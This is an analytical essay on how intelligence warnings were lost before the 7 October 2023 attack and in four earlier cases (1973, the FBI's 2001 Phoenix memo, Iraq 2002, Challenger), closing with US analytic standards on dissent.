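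The passages of V.'s email that Hanauer and Connell quote describe what an attack would look like but give no date or probability. Hanauer and Connell also found that the people who raised concerns expressed them very differently. Some only listed what they had seen, some said something was changing but weren't sure what it meant, and others were confident an invasion was coming. Without standard terms for likelihood and confidence, senior officers could easily dismiss each report as alarmist or not credible.

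### Why the reports stopped at the division

V.'s warning never reached Southern Command or its intelligence officer, according to Ilnai. About three weeks before the attack, Unit 8200 compiled a longer report titled "A detailed picture of Hamas training for a raid". It described Nukhba exercises in seizing outposts and communities and taking hostages back to Gaza. Unit 8200 sent the report to the division's intelligence unit but not to Southern Command's.

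This followed from how the army had divided the work. The division was responsible for intelligence on the Nukhba and on the strip of land between Gaza's last row of houses and the fence. The command covered tunnels, rockets and senior Hamas officers. A report on Nukhba training therefore went to the correct office, but that office was small and had little capacity for research. Hanauer and Connell cite a report that only three people in the division were studying Hamas's ground forces, whereas a regional command's intelligence unit has about 250 staff.

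Southern Command's indications and warnings department used to gather intelligence and look for departures from routine. In 2018 the command renamed the department and moved the gathering to the division, leaving the department to look for anomalies in what the division collected. Some officers objected that warning work needs duplication. After the change, fewer people outside the division could notice that its intelligence officer had misjudged a report.

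The lookouts faced a different problem, which was that some of their reports were dismissed. The lookouts, mostly young women doing military service, watched the border through cameras. One of them, Amit Yerushalmi, later testified that a convoy of about 30 trucks carrying armed men had driven along the fence three times a day, stopping at every position. Lookouts also reported people approaching the fence with maps, at first once or twice a week, then daily, then "nearly constantly", according to a press account that Hanauer and Connell quote. One lookout was told that these people were farmers. A senior commander threatened another with a court martial if she kept talking about "nonsense".

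Accounts differ on whether anyone used these reports. The father of a lookout who died in the attack said that the lookouts had entered their observations into a system and nobody had analysed them. Southern Command intelligence officials told Ilnai that they received the reports and took them seriously, but saw no change in Hamas's routine. Another source said that Hamas had sent one truck at first, then ten, and eventually 30 every morning, and that everyone had got used to it. If so, an officer who compared each day only with the day before would have missed a large change between the previous year and September.

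Southern Command began to examine Jericho Wall more seriously in the last months before the attack, but without much urgency. Participants in one discussion suggested returning to it "after the holidays". The army also set up red teams to question the belief that Hamas did not want a war, but the teams largely agreed with that belief when they reported at the end of September.

### The night of 6–7 October

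The Shin Bet had spent years on a secret operation to plant Israeli SIM cards in Gaza. Hamas did not know that Israel could detect when its fighters switched these cards on. The table is based on Ilnai's 2024 article, Hanauer and Connell, and Ilnai's later hour-by-hour account, *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Evening, 6 October | The Shin Bet sees dozens of SIM cards come on at once across Gaza, most of them linked to the Nukhba |
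| About 1.30 am | The Shin Bet and Southern Command alert Halevi's office |
| About 3.00 am | Finkelman hears that the Nukhba have not disappeared |
| 3.20 am | Halevi's office wakes him |
| 3.30 to 4.00 am | Halevi, Finkelman and the head of operations discuss the signs by phone |
| About 4.00 am | Rank-and-file Nukhba fighters receive the order to attack |
| About 6.30 am | The attack begins |

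The SIM cards were one of five warning signs that night, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, which describes the army's own inquiry of February 2025. Another was suspicious movement among Hamas's rocket forces. Officers found a plausible explanation for each sign, usually that something similar had happened before and come to nothing. Fighters had switched on the cards before, each time for what turned out to be an exercise, but this time they switched on far more cards over a wider area.

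Some signs were reassuring. The border had been unusually quiet all Friday. Officers also thought that Hamas might be on alert because leaks from an Israeli cabinet meeting had suggested that Israel was considering killing Hamas's leaders. Military Intelligence considered two explanations, an exercise and fear of an Israeli strike. These closely resemble the two routes to surprise that Finkelman had described fifteen months earlier.

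### How one missing sign outweighed the SIM cards

Southern Command's intelligence officer, a colonel who was at home on paternity leave, consulted an indicators and warnings model for a Nukhba raid. The command and the division had built it with Military Intelligence and the Shin Bet. Ilnai does not call the model AI or mention any software that calculated a score.

In the model, the key sign of a probable raid was many fighters' phones losing signal at once. Its designers assumed that raiders would approach through tunnels, where lookouts would not see them and phones would lose signal. The colonel asked Unit 8200 and the Shin Bet whether this had happened. Both said firmly that the phones were still in range and the Nukhba were going about their routine.

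The model therefore did not indicate a raid, but it did not account for the SIM cards either. The colonel told Finkelman that the other side was on higher alert, "but I don't understand why". Officers could not explain the cards, so they fell back on the usual explanation, an exercise.

No source gives the weight attached to each sign, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the chance of a raid on any night is 1 per cent, and this many SIM cards are 20 times as likely to come on before a raid as on another night. The cards alone would raise the chance to about 17 per cent. Suppose also that phones vanish before 95 per cent of raids and never on other nights. Phones are then 20 times less likely to stay in range before a raid than on another night. If they do stay in range, this cancels the effect of the cards, and the chance falls back to 1 per cent.

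The second step depends entirely on officers expecting Hamas to attack through tunnels. If they had thought an attack above ground, where phones would stay in range, was equally likely, the same phone evidence from Gaza would have lowered the chance only from 17 per cent to about 10.

Hamas did attack above ground, and the fighters took their phones with them. The assumption about tunnels had some basis. Hamas had used them extensively in 2014, and during the fighting of May 2021 Israel killed two Nukhba platoons that had gone down into approach tunnels. But Jericho Wall gave a reason to doubt the assumption. Southern Command's own conference summary of November 2022 briefly mentioned the plan and, on one of its about 60 pages, raised the possibility of a large assault above ground. V.'s warnings could therefore have changed how officers interpreted the evidence from the phones, even though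 V. didn't say when an attack would come.

Timing was another weakness. Ilnai reports that lower-ranking fighters heard about the attack only at about 4 am, during prayers, so many of them would have been behaving normally at 3 am whatever route Hamas had chosen. The army's inquiry found that hundreds of operatives knew by Friday evening, but most of the force still did not.

It is also unclear how well Israel could monitor the fighters' phones. The same inquiry found that Unit 8200 had a policy of not actively tracking lower-ranking operatives, and that Military Intelligence had no location data even on 7 October. This is hard to reconcile with Ilnai's report that Israel was monitoring the phones closely. If the inquiry is right, Southern Command gave the most weight to a sign that Israel could barely observe.

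### Nobody argued for a warning

According to Ilnai's sources, no intelligence officer in the Shin Bet, Unit 8200 or Military Intelligence's research division suggested a warning of a raid that night, so their superiors had none to ignore. "There wasn't even a debate," one said. Halevi's bureau chief told him that all intelligence officials agreed that Hamas was in its routine and that nothing unusual was likely soon.

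The officials' unanimity was weaker evidence than it sounded because they were relying largely on the same information. They were interpreting the same few signs, and one source estimated that 98 per cent of the intelligence reports reaching Southern Command came from Unit 8200.

Some officials had doubts, though. Before the call with Finkelman, Halevi wrote himself a note: "Do not think this is nothing." Hanauer and Connell cite a report that Halevi asked Military Intelligence to review its information without assuming that Hamas wanted to avoid war. They describe this as the first known request by a senior leader for an alternative analysis on Gaza. According to Israel National News, a retired general's team later found that the head of Military Intelligence had rejected a request for an assessment meeting after the SIM cards were activated. That request shows concern, but it did not amount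 to arguing that an attack was coming.

The officers who discussed the likelihood of an attack put it at almost zero. Yet the colonel could not explain the SIM cards, and a Military Intelligence investigation later found that the night's efforts to clarify the signs had produced no clear picture. The officers were therefore very sure of a conclusion that had weak support. A separate statement of analytic confidence might have exposed this, because someone would have had to say how little the officers understood.

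Hanauer and Connell recommend a formal dissent channel. Such a channel might have carried V.'s email to Southern Command in September, but there was no dissenting report to send on the night before the attack. The published accounts of that night's discussions do not mention the people who took Jericho Wall most seriously. Their earlier warnings could have helped only if someone had connected a large number of SIM cards with months of reports about raid training.

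A person involved in the army's investigations told Ilnai that several pieces of intelligence collected that night could perhaps have changed the picture, but that nobody analysed them in time, or they "got stuck in the pipeline". The army's inquiry also found that senior officers had received only partial information, and that an alert would probably have followed if one authority had seen everything. Investigators may overestimate how clear the full picture would have looked, because they know how the night ended.

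Even the precautions Halevi ordered were only partly carried out. He asked for ground forces at a beach and at the mouth of a known tunnel, the two places that worried him most. Nobody sent troops to the tunnel. At the beach, Finkelman relied on a squad that was already there every morning, although the division commander arranged for a small boat. Halevi also said that if anything happened, it would be in the morning, and told Finkelman to be ready, but no general alert followed.

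### Why did the officers explain the signs away?

The most common explanation is a fixed belief that Hamas was deterred. Israeli leaders thought that Hamas could not mount a large ground attack and that it wanted calm because it benefited from Gazans' wages in Israel and money from the Gulf. Hanauer and Connell argue that officers judged each report by whether it fitted this belief. The Shin Bet's own inquiry, summarised by Michigan Public (2025), found that Israel had made a related error in concluding that any major attack would come from several fronts at once, not from Gaza alone. Michael Milshtein, a former head of Palestinian affairs in Military Intelligence, sees a repeat of the failure before the 1973 war, and in *50 years and one day* (2026) he blames groupthink, contempt for the enemy and too much faith in technology.

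This belief explains why drills looked like showmanship and why SIM cards suggested an exercise. Hamas encouraged it, such as by giving Israel intelligence on a rival group in May 2023. But V. and a few colleagues had much of the same evidence and reached a different conclusion, so the belief alone doesn't explain why their view failed to spread.

Rank and sexism may help to explain that. The lookouts and V. were junior, and many of them were women. Surviving lookouts have said that officers ignored them because they were women who challenged the accepted view. The threat of a court martial shows how little standing they had. People who had worked with the division's and the command's intelligence officers told Ilnai that both were capable but resisted other views and tended to silence those around them.

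It is harder to say how much difference the women's sex made, because none of the accounts compares their reports with similar ones from male conscripts. Sexism may have made the reports easier to dismiss. But the male head of the army's devil's advocate unit, who had more status and direct access to senior officers, also warned them in September, including the head of Military Intelligence, and could not change the prevailing view either.

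An earlier alarm may have made the division's commander, Avi Rosenfeld, more cautious about raising the alert. One night in 2023, his intelligence unit concluded that an attack was imminent. Rosenfeld put the whole sector on alert, with commandos in ambush, attack helicopters overhead and drones along the fence, but no attack came. A few months later, he knew about the SIM cards but did not raise the alert.

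Ilnai suggests that Rosenfeld relied on Military Intelligence and the Shin Bet, which were not predicting an attack. A false alarm can make people reluctant to act on the next warning, but nobody in Ilnai's account says that this happened to Rosenfeld. The deployment may also have frightened the attackers off, in which case the first alarm was not false.

Another recent incident had the opposite effect and led Halevi's staff to wake him on 7 October, Ilnai (2026) reports. A few weeks earlier, Military Intelligence had received a vague report that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, was about to kill Moshe Ya'alon, a former defence minister. The staff thought the report too weak to justify waking Halevi. A bomb then went off on Ya'alon's usual cycling route, and Halevi was angry that nobody had called him.

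### Protecting the source

Halevi and his officers also worried that a visible response would reveal that Israel could track the SIM cards. Halevi had spent much of his career protecting intelligence sources. As head of operations in Military Intelligence, he had developed a system in which one person for each region controlled how much intelligence reached field units. In the hours before the attack, he told officers to stay awake but not to make a "festival" of it, because Hamas would then realise that Israel was on to it. Before Halevi's call, another general had told a senior air force officer to avoid any conspicuous action, and the officer went back to sleep until the sirens sounded.

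Secrecy explains the muted response better than it explains the mistaken judgment. The officers thought an attack very unlikely, so a precaution did not seem worth losing a source that had taken years to build. They would probably have accepted that loss if they had thought an attack likely. Secrecy may still have affected the estimate by leaving many officers with only fragments of the evidence.

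The army's inquiry concluded that Israel could have raised its readiness without exposing its sources. One former senior officer told Ilnai that protecting the source was not Halevi's main reason, and that he used secrecy to stop subordinates from acting without his approval. Others who know him believed his concern for the source was sincere. Ilnai found no written army doctrine for weighing the value of a source against the need to act on its information, so the decision depended heavily on the judgment of a few people in the middle of the night.

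### Did a turn to AI erode the habit of warning?

*Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation of Unit 8200 reprinted by the NZ Herald, reports that low-level analysts in the unit could once bypass their immediate bosses and warn senior commanders directly. Two former senior leaders said that a focus on AI had eroded this "culture of warning", and that this was a significant reason the attack came as a surprise. They said an experienced analyst who had uncovered Hamas's plans could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time.

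The article reports that by October 2023, 60 per cent of the unit's staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier, and that its leaders had cut Arabic specialists and removed several officers they considered resistant to AI. Reports to senior commanders didn't indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, and one former official doubted that even the people preparing the reports always knew. An internal audit found that some of the language software failed to interpret important Arabic slang.

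Roni Numa, a retired general leading a later inquiry, made a similar criticism in July 2026. He said he had been shocked to find "very serious people" who believed speech-to-text software could replace Arabic experts, according to Israel National News.

Yitzhak Ben-Israel, another retired general, thinks the criticism of Unit 8200 is exaggerated. He told *The Jerusalem Post* that the unit's job is to collect intelligence, and that it did collect the key points about Hamas's plans and pass them to the analysts responsible for judging them. He argued that if collectors also took on analysis, they might do it badly. Former officials of the unit disagreed, saying that collectors should be able to challenge the analysts' conclusions because analysts often see only the unit's finished reports and know less about how reliable the original material is.

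The record partly supports Ben-Israel. Unit 8200 sent the division a report describing the raid training, and the division's intelligence officer read and answered V.'s warning. But intelligence sent to one office did not always reach others. Hanauer and Connell report that Unit 8200 briefed the head of Military Intelligence for 90 minutes on 3 October and did not mention its analysts' warnings about Gaza.

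In these accounts, a person read V.'s report and rejected it, and software did not rank it too low, give it a low score or leave it out of a summary. AI may have contributed indirectly, by changing whom the unit hired and whom its commanders listened to, but that claim relies mainly on anonymous former officers. Some of the gaps in coverage resulted more simply from cutbacks. In 2021, Military Intelligence reduced the number of Unit 8200 staff working on Gaza and stopped collecting there overnight and at weekends, because it considered Iran and other targets more important.

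### What the inquiries have found

A panel under Sami Turgeman, a retired general who once led Southern Command, reviewed 25 of the army's internal inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. According to Lappin (2025), in *'Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness'*, the panel's findings, which appeared in November 2025, identified six main causes, including a mistaken view of Hamas and a failure to engage with Jericho Wall. The panel said that direct intelligence "could and should have led to an alert" if officers had analysed it properly. i24NEWS reports that the panel reached a similar conclusion about the intelligence that accumulated on the final night before the attack.

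This seems to contradict Ilnai's sources, who say that the night's intelligence did not amount to a warning. Both could be right, because the SIM cards and rocket movements were ambiguous on their own but would have looked more serious beside the invasion plan and the reports of raid training. One critic of the panel, retired colonel Hanan Shai, argued that it described the failures without explaining their causes. He also said that commanders, not intelligence officers, are responsible for interpreting the situation.

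Turgeman's panel found that many of the army's inquiries were inadequate and that none had properly examined how the army handled Jericho Wall. According to All Israel News, the panel described a "black hole" between August 2022 and the attack, when nobody monitored the plan continuously. The army then appointed Numa and five other former senior officers to investigate, according to The Times of Israel's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel on Hamas attack*. Later in November 2025 the new chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, dismissed several senior officers and reprimanded others.

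Numa's inquiry covers only the military, not political leaders. Testimony to the inquiry suggests that V. was one of two or three relatively junior intelligence officers who insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. In July 2026 Numa still described the work as unfinished. *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026) reports that Israel had not set up a state commission of inquiry by the third anniversary of the attack, and that critics of the government warned that evidence could disappear with further delay.

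Personnel may have remained afraid to speak up even after officers lost their posts. In August 2026 the October Council, an Israeli group campaigning over the attack, published a report based on accounts from soldiers, lookouts and security officials. The report found that personnel were still afraid to raise warnings, according to *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns* (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026).

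## Where were earlier warnings lost?

The attack of 7 October 2023 came fifty years and a day after Egypt and Syria started the Yom Kippur War with a surprise attack on Israel. In 1973, too, a junior officer in Southern Command wrote a warning that went no higher than his superior. Three American warnings got further before they failed. In 2001, a memo about terrorists and aviation colleges reached FBI headquarters and sat in a queue. In 2002, two agencies' doubts about Iraq's nuclear programme appeared in the official estimate, but the estimate's main judgment prevailed. In 1986, engineers argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger and lost when managers expected them to prove that the launch was unsafe.

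### Israel, 1973: a superior who did not pass it on

Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov studied the Egyptian army for Southern Command, which then faced Egypt across the Suez Canal. Egypt was massing troops there, apparently for an exercise. Siman-Tov wrote two papers, on 1 and 3 October, warning that the troops might be preparing for war. His superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, shared headquarters' view that war was unlikely and did not forward them. Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, learned of the papers only months after the war.

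The Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry, blamed the wider failure largely on what officers called "the conception", the belief that Egypt would not attack until its air force could strike deep into Israel, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. Zeira had also promised the army enough warning of any war to call up its reserves, and the army based its defence plans on that promise. On 5 October, his branch still rated the probability of war "low" and even "lower than low". At about 4:30 the next morning, Zeira warned that war would begin at 6 pm, but it began at 2 pm.

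Evidence against the conception had arrived months earlier. *A Short Journey to the Heart of the Intelligence Failure* (Bar-Joseph, 2023), a study written for Military Intelligence in 1998, describes a meeting in October 1972 at which President Anwar Sadat told Egypt's commanders to prepare for war with the weapons they already had. Reports of that meeting reached Israel in January 1973, but Military Intelligence's assessment the following month still relied on Egypt's awareness of its own weakness. By mid-1973, Israel also knew much of Egypt's plan for crossing the canal, according to the Jewish Virtual Library.

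Like Siman-Tov, the intelligence chiefs of the navy and Northern Command doubted the official view. By 5 October, five of the six senior analysts covering Egypt and Syria in Military Intelligence's research department thought war was certain or highly likely. Ministers did not know this, because the department gave them a single estimate and no other body was responsible for producing one. A majority vote among the six analysts would have produced the warning that the official estimate left out.

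Other warnings were lost elsewhere. Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that Military Intelligence reprimanded an officer who had warned that Syria would attack. The Times of Israel reports that Zeira received an explicit warning nearly 24 hours before the war and kept it from the government for more than ten hours.

Israel also had secret listening devices inside Egypt, which its leaders saw as insurance against a surprise attack. Historians say Zeira refused to switch them on earlier for fear of losing them, though he denied it. They ran for only a few hours in the days before the war and picked up nothing unusual, which leaders found reassuring. Software that combines signs could make the same mistake if it recorded "no signal" without recording whether the device was on.

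The commission thought the chief of staff, David Elazar, should have recommended calling up some reserves as a precaution at the start of that week, even though he did not know what Egypt intended, because the forces across the border were already fully ready to attack.

### Did the spring alert make October's warnings harder to believe?

In April and May 1973, reports indicated that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Elazar and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, prepared the army for war in an alert known as Blue-White. Zeira disagreed and advised calm, and his reputation rose when no attack came. By October, the people most likely to favour mobilising had apparently been wrong once already, at considerable expense.

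Zeira's success in May was weak evidence of good judgment. Suppose one such crisis in ten ends in war. An analyst with perfect insight would be right every time, but one who always said "no war" would still be right nine times out of ten. If Zeira's colleagues had thought there was a 50 per cent chance that he had perfect insight, his success in May should have raised their estimate only to about 53 per cent. After a false alarm, officers have felt the burden of the precaution but can only imagine the loss it might have averted. They may then raise their alert threshold even though neither the burden nor the potential loss has changed.

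The alarm may not have been false, though. Bar-Joseph notes that much of the evidence points to real Egyptian preparations for war that spring, so Egypt may have postponed its attack. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) disputes the usual story in a different way. It uses minutes from the time to argue that Israeli leaders had not thought war imminent, and that they called up reserves for an Independence Day parade.

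On this account, the real concern was that Libyan and Iraqi aircraft had reached Egypt in April, which met the conception's condition for war. The government told the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer, but the army ignored that instruction when the time came. If this is right, the spring forecast was sound and people forgot it. Officers who remembered it as a false alarm could still have become harder to convince.

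### The FBI, 2001: a lead that an analyst closed

On 10 July 2001, Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, wrote a memo suggesting that Osama bin Laden was sending students to American aviation colleges to prepare for attacks on civil aviation. He described four people his office had investigated and seven associates of one of them. He asked headquarters to consider contacting the colleges, consulting other intelligence agencies and obtaining visa records. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005), reconstructed what happened next.

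The Phoenix office did not upload the memo to the FBI's case system until 27 July. Three days later, an assistant at headquarters assigned it to an analyst in a unit that handled other radical groups. She thought it belonged with the bin Laden unit, and a colleague there agreed to take it. On 7 August the first analyst closed the lead (the system's term for a request for action) with the note "no action at this time". Her unit chief had told staff to close leads promptly.

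The colleague listed research steps on a sticky note and emailed the memo to a field office analyst, who did not reply. She briefly told her acting chief about it but did not return to it before 11 September, because she was handling more urgent threats. The system therefore showed the lead as closed although nobody had done the research. None of this broke the FBI's rules.

Williams addressed the memo to eight named people, but only three of them saw it before the attacks, and no supervisor at headquarters read it. The software notified only the person assigned to the lead, so anyone else had to search for their own name to find it.

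Two of this memo's three readers worked on bin Laden, although people often say it never reached the right experts. Both doubted the theory because they knew that Middle Eastern students commonly trained at American flight schools, and they thought the links to bin Laden were weak. The reader in New York considered the theory faulty but never told Williams, who might have answered the objection or found better evidence.

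The memo never reached anyone whose job was to look for patterns across cases. The only FBI analyst doing that work on bin Laden had moved to another unit in July. On 16 August, agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a student pilot whose flight school had found him suspicious. The headquarters unit that had closed Williams's lead also handled the Moussaoui case, but nobody there connected the two.

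The Office of the Inspector General concluded that the memo deserved analysis and wider circulation, but could not say that either would have uncovered the September plot. Williams called the memo a hunch, marked it "routine" and expected an answer to take at least a couple of months. Under the system's default deadline of 60 days, a lead uploaded on 27 July would have been due on 25 September.

### Iraq, 2002: dissents that everyone could read

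In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted on authorising war, US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons. This time the majority raised the alarm and the dissenters warned that the majority's evidence was weak. Most agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. One of their main reasons was that Iraq had tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for centrifuges to enrich uranium.

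The Energy Department, which employed the government's leading centrifuge specialists, thought the tubes were probably not for the nuclear programme. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research thought they were more likely for artillery rockets, and saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme. The estimate's opening summary included both objections.

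The Energy Department's objection lost much of its force because the department accepted, on other grounds, that the programme had restarted. It therefore sided with the majority on the headline question, leaving the State Department's bureau as the only dissenter. If, for example, the other evidence made a restart 60 per cent likely, and tubes meant for centrifuges would raise this to 90, an agency that rejected the tube evidence would still answer "yes". A count of the agencies' answers would not show the 30-point difference.

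The dissents became vaguer as the findings reached wider audiences. A public version released that month attributed the doubts about the tubes to "some" specialists, without naming the agencies or identifying which knew most about centrifuges. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations in February 2003 that experts disagreed about the tubes, but that most American experts thought they were for centrifuges. He reported the majority view accurately, but gave listeners little reason to prefer the minority view.

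After the invasion, inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the available intelligence had indicated the aluminium tubes were for rockets, and that most of the estimate's main judgments were overstated or unsupported. Later US analytic standards were partly a response to this failure. A more prominent dissent might still not have prevented the war, because the case for it also rested on chemical and biological weapons, about which the State Department's bureau had made the same mistake as the majority.

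### Challenger, 1986: who had to prove what

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments, with rubber O-rings to stop hot gas from escaping through the joints. On the evening before Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986, the company's engineers warned NASA by teleconference that cold weather could keep the rings from sealing. They recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far, and the forecast was much colder than that.

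NASA managers challenged the recommendation not to launch, and Thiokol's managers withdrew to discuss it. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then approved the launch. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, later told the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry, that the engineers had been expected to prove beyond doubt that launching was unsafe. Normally, engineers had to show that a launch was safe. The NASA managers on the call did not tell the officials who made the final decision that Thiokol had first recommended against launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

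Reversing the burden of proof has the same effect as raising an alert threshold. An engineer who sees a 10 per cent chance of disaster can stop a launch that needs proof of safety, but not one that goes ahead unless someone proves it is dangerous. A delay would have done far less harm than losing a shuttle and its crew, so the threshold for postponing should have been very low.

The engineers' evidence was also stronger than it looked that night. Participants compared the temperatures of earlier flights on which O-rings had been damaged. Some had been cold and some warm, so temperature seemed to make little difference. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage and found that all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below had damaged rings, compared with only three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above.

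If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about one in 300. The flights without damage were missing from the evidence, and only they could show how rare damage was in warm weather.

### The warnings nobody remembers

People who study lost warnings can repeat the mistake made in the Challenger discussion by looking only at disasters. Investigators start with an attack or an accident and work backwards to find who predicted it. They seldom look for people who warned just as firmly of things that never happened.

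Suppose a service ignores 1,000 lone warnings over several years. Ten prove right, and an inquiry follows each of the attacks they predicted. The inquiries' reports would include only the ignored warnings that were right, although 99% of those in the service's files were wrong. Acting on every warning would make sense only if the loss averted by heeding a correct one were more than 100 times the cost of each precaution. A phone call about each warning might meet that test, but calling up the reserves each time probably wouldn't.

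The chief of the FBI unit that first received Williams's memo said he reviewed 30 to 45 memos a day. At that rate, he would have reviewed roughly 900 to 1,350 others between the day the memo reached his unit and the day before the attacks. Some probably contained hunches that seemed just as plausible at the time.

Archives can also distort our view of what analysts saw. Yoel Ben-Porat, who commanded Israel's signals intelligence unit in 1973, later spent four years gathering about 1,500 pages of material from before the war. Bar-Joseph, who relied on this collection, cautions that almost all its raw reports are warnings. Other evidence suggests that reassuring reports really were scarce, but analysts saw a different mix of reports from the one in the collection.

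The original files may instead have lacked most of the reports that contradicted the conception. In *7 October*, Bar (2024) recalls Ben-Porat saying in 1980 that those reports had never been filed because they were judged unreliable. A triage tool trained on such files would learn the conception, and it would appear to work well when tested on the same files.

Knowing the outcome changes how people read even a complete archive. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 by giving people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those told how it ended rated that ending as more predictable than those who weren't, even when asked to ignore what they knew. Siman-Tov's reports are similarly hard to read now without thinking of the war that followed. Participants' memories also change, and Bar-Joseph warns that some of those interviewed about 1973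 had to explain their own responsibility for what happened.

Dissenters are sometimes badly wrong. Team B, a panel of outside experts that challenged the CIA's view of the Soviet Union in 1976, overstated several Soviet threats. The four cases therefore cannot show how often a lone warning should be believed. They are better evidence about how warnings were handled, because some faults would have stopped correct and mistaken warnings alike. The FBI's software notified only one of the eight people named on Williams's memo, which would have been a fault even if no attack had followed.

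### Are such failures inevitable?

Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence about an enemy's plans is usually ambiguous, and the same troop movements can fit an exercise or an invasion. Analysts who recognise this hedge their judgments, which leaves busy leaders free to follow their existing beliefs. Betts thought that in the best-known failures, leaders had made the most important mistakes more often than analysts had.

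Betts also argued that remedies for one fault tend to create another. Planning for the worst case is expensive, can provoke the enemy, and produces so many alarms that people stop listening. Giving leaders several competing assessments can confuse them or let them choose the one they like. An official critic who objects to everything becomes easy to ignore. Reforms weaken as people forget the failure that prompted them. Since some failures would happen whatever a government did, Betts recommended planning to survive them.

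Later events support parts of this argument. After 1973, Israel set up additional analysis departments, a unit to argue against the accepted view and a warning model based on signs of war. Bar, a former Israeli intelligence officer, says that these safeguards had eroded by October 2023. Bar-Joseph says it is unclear whether anyone has properly studied how well the unit worked, or how well a related invitation for officers to report dissent directly to their chief worked. He also notes that Military Intelligence doubted Sadat's peace offers until the eve of his visit to Jerusalem in 1977, so the changes had not ended its attachment to old beliefs.

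After the attacks, the FBI responded to the Phoenix memo with a senior official's order that counterterrorism leads at headquarters go to supervisors as well as analysts. Under that order, someone with more authority would have seen Williams's memo, but supervisors who were already reviewing dozens of memos a day also had more to read.

Critics of Betts's view reply that many failures have specific causes that people could have fixed. Bar-Joseph now attributes the 1973 failure mainly to individuals, particularly Zeira and Yona Bendman, the senior analyst for Egypt, who ruled out war until it began. Other officers read much of the same evidence correctly, so different appointments might have led to a warning. This argument is persuasive about 1973 but less useful in advance. Zeira's confidence had looked like sound judgment in May, and stubbornness is hard to distinguish from sound judgment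 until the outcome is known.

Amy Zegart, another political scientist, emphasised organisations instead. In *Spying Blind* (2007), she identified 23 opportunities that the CIA and FBI missed before September 2001 and traced them largely to the agencies' structure, culture and incentives. The Inspector General also blamed the FBI's systems more than the analysts who handled the memo. Counting missed opportunities after an attack risks hindsight bias, but some of the defects were visible beforehand, such as software that didn't notify people when they had mail.

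Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) addresses the selection problem more directly by comparing failures with attacks that intelligence helped prevent. Dahl found that general warnings were often available in both, and that preventing an attack usually required precise, tactical intelligence and leaders willing to listen. By that standard, Williams's memo was unlikely to prompt action on its own and was most useful as a reason to collect more precise intelligence.

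Betts accepted that reforms could bring modest improvements, so much of the disagreement is about how large those improvements are and what drawbacks come with them. The drawbacks vary widely. Notifying everyone named on a memo takes little effort and triggers no military alert, whereas mobilising an army on one lieutenant's word is expensive and may provoke the war it is meant to prevent. The safeguards in the table are inferred from the four cases, and nobody can rerun those cases to test them.

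| Case | Where the warning was lost | Safeguard that might have held |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1973 | A superior did not pass it on | Send a copy to a second office, and show leaders how the specialists are divided |
| FBI, 2001 | An analyst closed the lead before anyone had done the research | Notify everyone named, and keep the lead open until someone records a result |
| Iraq, 2002 | The headline and public summary outweighed the printed dissents | Beside each disputed claim, name the dissenting agency, its expertise and its reason |
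| Challenger, 1986 | Managers reversed the burden of proof in the launch review | Require proof of safety, and send the engineers' original advice to the final decision-maker |

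## What do US intelligence standards require of dissent, and do machine scores meet them?

After the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The act created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and required it to put someone in charge of analytic quality. It also required finished intelligence to be timely, objective, independent of politics, and based on all available sources and proper methods. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024) traces today's analytic standards to these requirements.

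Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the standards. Mike McConnell, then director of national intelligence, issued the first version on 21 June 2007, according to FAS's *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX*. James Clapper signed a revised version in January 2015, and ODNI has amended it at least twice since. A December 2022 amendment strengthened the role of the analytic ombuds, who hears analysts' complaints about bias and political pressure. The head of ODNI's standards group once also served as ombuds, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, but the ombuds is now barred from holding any other job at ODNI. A later amendment requires agency heads to train analysts in the standards every year. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included the directive in July 2026.

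### Where disagreement appears in the directive

Directive 203 has nine "tradecraft" standards. They require analysts to:

1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods
2. explain the uncertainty in their main judgments
3. distinguish information from assumptions and judgments
4. analyse alternatives
5. address what matters to the customer (the official who will use the analysis)
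6. argue clearly and logically
7. explain how their judgments have changed or stayed the same
8. make accurate judgments
9. use visual information where it helps

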